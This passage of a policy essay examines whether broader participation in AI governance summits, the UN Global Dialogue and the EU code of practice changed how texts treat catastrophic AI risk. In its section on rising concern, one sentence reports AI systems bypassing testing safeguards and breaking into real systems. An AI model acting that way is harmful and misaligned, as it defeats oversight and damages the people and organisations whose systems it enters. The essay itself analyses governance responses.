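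The host country also matters. France itself had put access near the top of the summit's agenda, as French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* shows in its account of how the French envoy, Anne Bouverot, was presenting the event. The 60 signatories were therefore not solely responsible for the 2025 statement. Less than two years later, France hosted the talks behind the Paris Call, which were mostly about dangerous models. About 50 people took part in those talks in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

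These two Paris texts are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the host and president were the same. The smaller group produced the text on severe risk. But much else changed in the 21 months between the texts, including the mood and purpose of the meeting.

US policy explains part of the pattern. The United States signed the Seoul statement under President Biden. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the US did not sign. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough. A year later the US signed in New Delhi, where the statement contained little to object to. The US probably would not have signed if India had included thresholds.

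The US stayed away from the UN Dialogue, however (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), so American policy is a poor explanation for what happened there. US reluctance may even have helped produce the stricter texts. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe Western leaders who thought Washington was reluctant to address the risks and decided to act themselves. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's, Mark Carney, and said the reply, "Of course. We're in," came within ten minutes.

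World leaders have also become more concerned about AI. Three raised concerns about it at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Finnish and Norwegian call refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. Several such incidents became public only after the Geneva Dialogue in early July.

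The texts divide almost as neatly by date as by size. The three from February 2025 to July 2026 are mainly about access and cooperation, and the three since September all deal with keeping frontier AI under control. Only Seoul doesn't fit this pattern. A broad meeting held after the mood changed would help separate the effect of mood from that of size, and Bridgetown comes closest to being one.

### What happened in Bridgetown

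Barbados, one of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the AI governance initiatives in the UN's 2024 count, hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. A small island state hosting such a summit suggests that wider participation does not always move the agenda away from danger. 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that the participants came from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society.

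Xinhua reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, alongside the proposal for shared regional pools of chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. On this view, governments need engineers and computing power to keep their people safe.

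The demands for human control and for computing may have come from different countries. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ranne had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits, since the call was made two months earlier. If Ranne is right, two rich countries influenced a wider group on human control. Poorer countries had already been demanding computing for years.

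The formal Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but the published accounts mention no sum or deadline. Safety measures appeared instead in Guterres's separate call for a risk framework, which also asked for support so that every country could implement them, according to allAfrica.

Bridgetown is one meeting, and the UN's choice of theme mattered as much as Barbados's. Still, the meeting is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim that involving more countries reduces attention to catastrophe.

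### When "capacity" means safety

The claim also depends on treating capacity and safety as separate subjects, though help with evaluating models and reporting incidents counts as both. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides" at the Geneva Dialogue, according to eTrade for all.

Testing AI systems in local languages is another measure that someone sorting declarations could put under either "safety" or "development". A brief from the UN's scientific panel recommended that countries do this, according to allAfrica. It found that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

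The Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries, told the UN in July that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, quotes this and warns that countries which receive computing power on someone else's terms get "dependency with better access". So a demand for capacity can also be a demand for influence, but two-page declarations rarely make clear whether countries want influence or just cheap chips.

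Documents can use the same word and mean different things. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys told the Dialogue's safety session that the company had tried and failed to use AI to match up different countries' rules (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). In an international standard, for instance, "transparency" meant explaining a model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it meant providing evidence such as system logs. Counting how often declarations mention "testing" would have the same problem.

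### How the UN's mandate took shape

A year before the Dialogue met, the General Assembly settled much of what the Dialogue could say. Its resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set up the Dialogue and the scientific panel, and the title refers to their "terms of reference and modalities" (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the text by consensus.

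The starting point was a set of proposals from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI in September 2024. The Global Digital Compact, which states adopted that month, accepted the ideas of a panel and a dialogue and left the details for later. The resolution then narrowed them:

| | Advisory body's proposal, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Panel's work | An annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | An annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus thematic briefs |
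| Money for poorer countries | A global fund for AI | Left to separate talks |

The term "non-prescriptive" matters most for acceptable risk because it means the panel may report that a type of model raises the chance of a blackout, but may not tell governments what increase to accept. The experts therefore don't make that value judgment. The Dialogue has no power to set limits either, so the resolution gave nobody the job of setting them.

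The resolution also excluded military AI. In 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, and both covered only non-military systems. The two main developer states had therefore already agreed on this limit before negotiations on the panel began. Many smaller states want a ban on autonomous weapons but have had to pursue it elsewhere.

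Developing countries can more plausibly claim credit for the rules on who sits on the panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Without the limit on nationality, Americans could have taken many more of the seats. But the advisory body had also recommended a geographically balanced panel, and rich countries had little reason to resist, so it is impossible to say that developing countries won these rules against opposition.

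It is even harder to credit particular phrases to particular governments, because states negotiate General Assembly resolutions in informal meetings, which the UN does not officially record.

According to Schoemaker, the separate funding talks have produced a proposal for a $3 billion fund and a network of training centres, with candidates in more than 20 countries. The next chance to widen the mandate is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Schoemaker argues that a procedural decision about the review's scope could determine how much say countries with little leverage will have.

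### What the Dialogue did with its submissions

More than half of the written suggestions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant, according to Aneja and Gupta. They found it unclear how, or how much, the organisers would use the suggestions.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas in which the co-chairs saw growing agreement:

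- AI is promising if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

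Nobody could use this list to decide whether to release a model. Participants had made much more specific requests. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint paper by five coalitions, asked the co-chairs to make precaution the baseline for developing AI and to call for bans or moratoria on some systems. Its examples included mass biometric surveillance, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas includes precaution or bans.

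A broad range of participants did raise catastrophic risk, but it was dropped in the search for "convergence". Access to AI is more likely to be kept because hardly anyone opposes it in principle. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) concluded that only one recurring theme in the statements could lead to real commitments: universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it.

The summary does not simply follow the largest bloc, though. Human rights became one of the four areas even though, as EJIL: Talk! notes, the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention them. Uruguay, which spoke for the bloc, did mention them in its own national statement. A bloc of well over 100 governments can speak jointly partly because it leaves out whatever they disagree about, so its statements can make developing countries look more alike, and less interested in some subjects, than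 they are.

The agenda also had an effect. The resolution lists safe AI systems and the compatibility of national rules separately, so the narrow framing of the safety session came from the United Nations organisers. Aneja and Gupta criticise the decision to put opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights because it assumed that more AI is desirable. They write from Goa, India, which is another reason to doubt that "the Global South" wanted access first.

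### A thousand participants in Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of consultation in one respect, because its drafts are public. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up when work began in September 2024, including AI developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July.

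The list of risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess got shorter:

| First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025, and final code |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Kept, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | No longer a separate item |
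| Large-scale discrimination | Moved to a list of other risks to consider |

Civil society groups objected strongly to the change on discrimination, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The drafters had a reasonable legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their own lists of further risks. The objections seem to have influenced the code, but the members of parliament may deserve more of the credit than the hundreds of other participants.

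The criteria for accepting a risk changed less. The first draft already relied on severity tiers that each company would define, and later versions mainly added detail on how to justify and apply them. After three rounds of comments in a process with a thousand participants, companies still decided which risks were acceptable.

Developers also had better access than most participants because they attended separate workshops with the experts who wrote the code. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave developers a structural advantage. The EU could defend the workshops by arguing that only developers knew whether a test was workable, but that argument doesn't apply to deciding how much risk to accept.

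Companies may have had their largest influence before the drafting started. Stelling and a different group of colleagues compared the third draft with documents that AI companies had already published. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This overlap could mean that the experts deferred to industry or that they sensibly borrowed practices that already worked.

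Governments outside Europe had no formal part in drafting the code, though some of the experts came from North America. The US government wrote to the European Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, and Meta later refused to sign it. The code kept its risk tiers and external evaluations, but the US could at least make its objections heard from outside. Malawi, whose hospitals face the same models, also had no formal role in the drafting and lacked that influence.

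### Looking for a limit or a test

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so no such limit can be traced to an underrepresented country. It is less clear whether any tests can be traced to one.

Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which includes mandatory testing, and Sierra Leone, notably one of the 118, signed the Paris Call. But Zeff and colleagues' account suggests that a few Western leaders started the September call and recruited others. A clause about not "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" may have been added to secure African signatures, or it may equally have been in Støre's first draft. Only earlier versions or someone present at the drafting could settle that.

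Costa Rica has come closest to making an identifiable contribution. In Geneva its science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of measures to advance before the 2027 Dialogue. According to the UN transcript, the list included comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports, and methods of testing models in several languages. Countries would work towards recognising one another's test results. This would help countries with no testing institute, because a government in San José, for example, could accept a certificate from Singapore or London.

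Four months later, the Paris Call promised comparable evaluations and agreement on how to classify incidents. These promises resemble Costa Rica's proposal, but they may have come from elsewhere. Costa Rica did not sign the Paris Call at first, the existing network of government institutes was already trying to make its tests comparable, and Guterres had asked for common baselines and verification methods the day before Bogantes Zamora spoke. The Paris Call does not include the most distinctive part of Costa Rica's proposal, testing in Spanish variants, Indigenous languages and creoles. As an OECD member, Costa Rica is also better connected than most countries that build no frontier AI.

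A comparison by Japan suggests that membership may matter less than either side of the argument assumes. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said in the same session that officials had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with the framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They found many more similarities than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. Japan launched the G7 process, so it has a stake in that result, and ASEAN may have borrowed from the G7.

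This evidence is thin. There are seven declarations, most less than a year old, and they required very little of the governments that signed them. Governments may sign a nonbinding text that they would contest if it were binding. No summit has been repeated with different participants for comparison. The failure to find influence is also weak evidence that there was none, since most of the bargaining happened in private.

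Costa Rica's list at least allows a fair test, because it was public, specific and had a date attached. The second Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May 2027. If governments have adopted shared risk classes by then, and the drafts show that they started from Costa Rica's wording, that would be the first traceable case of its kind in AI.
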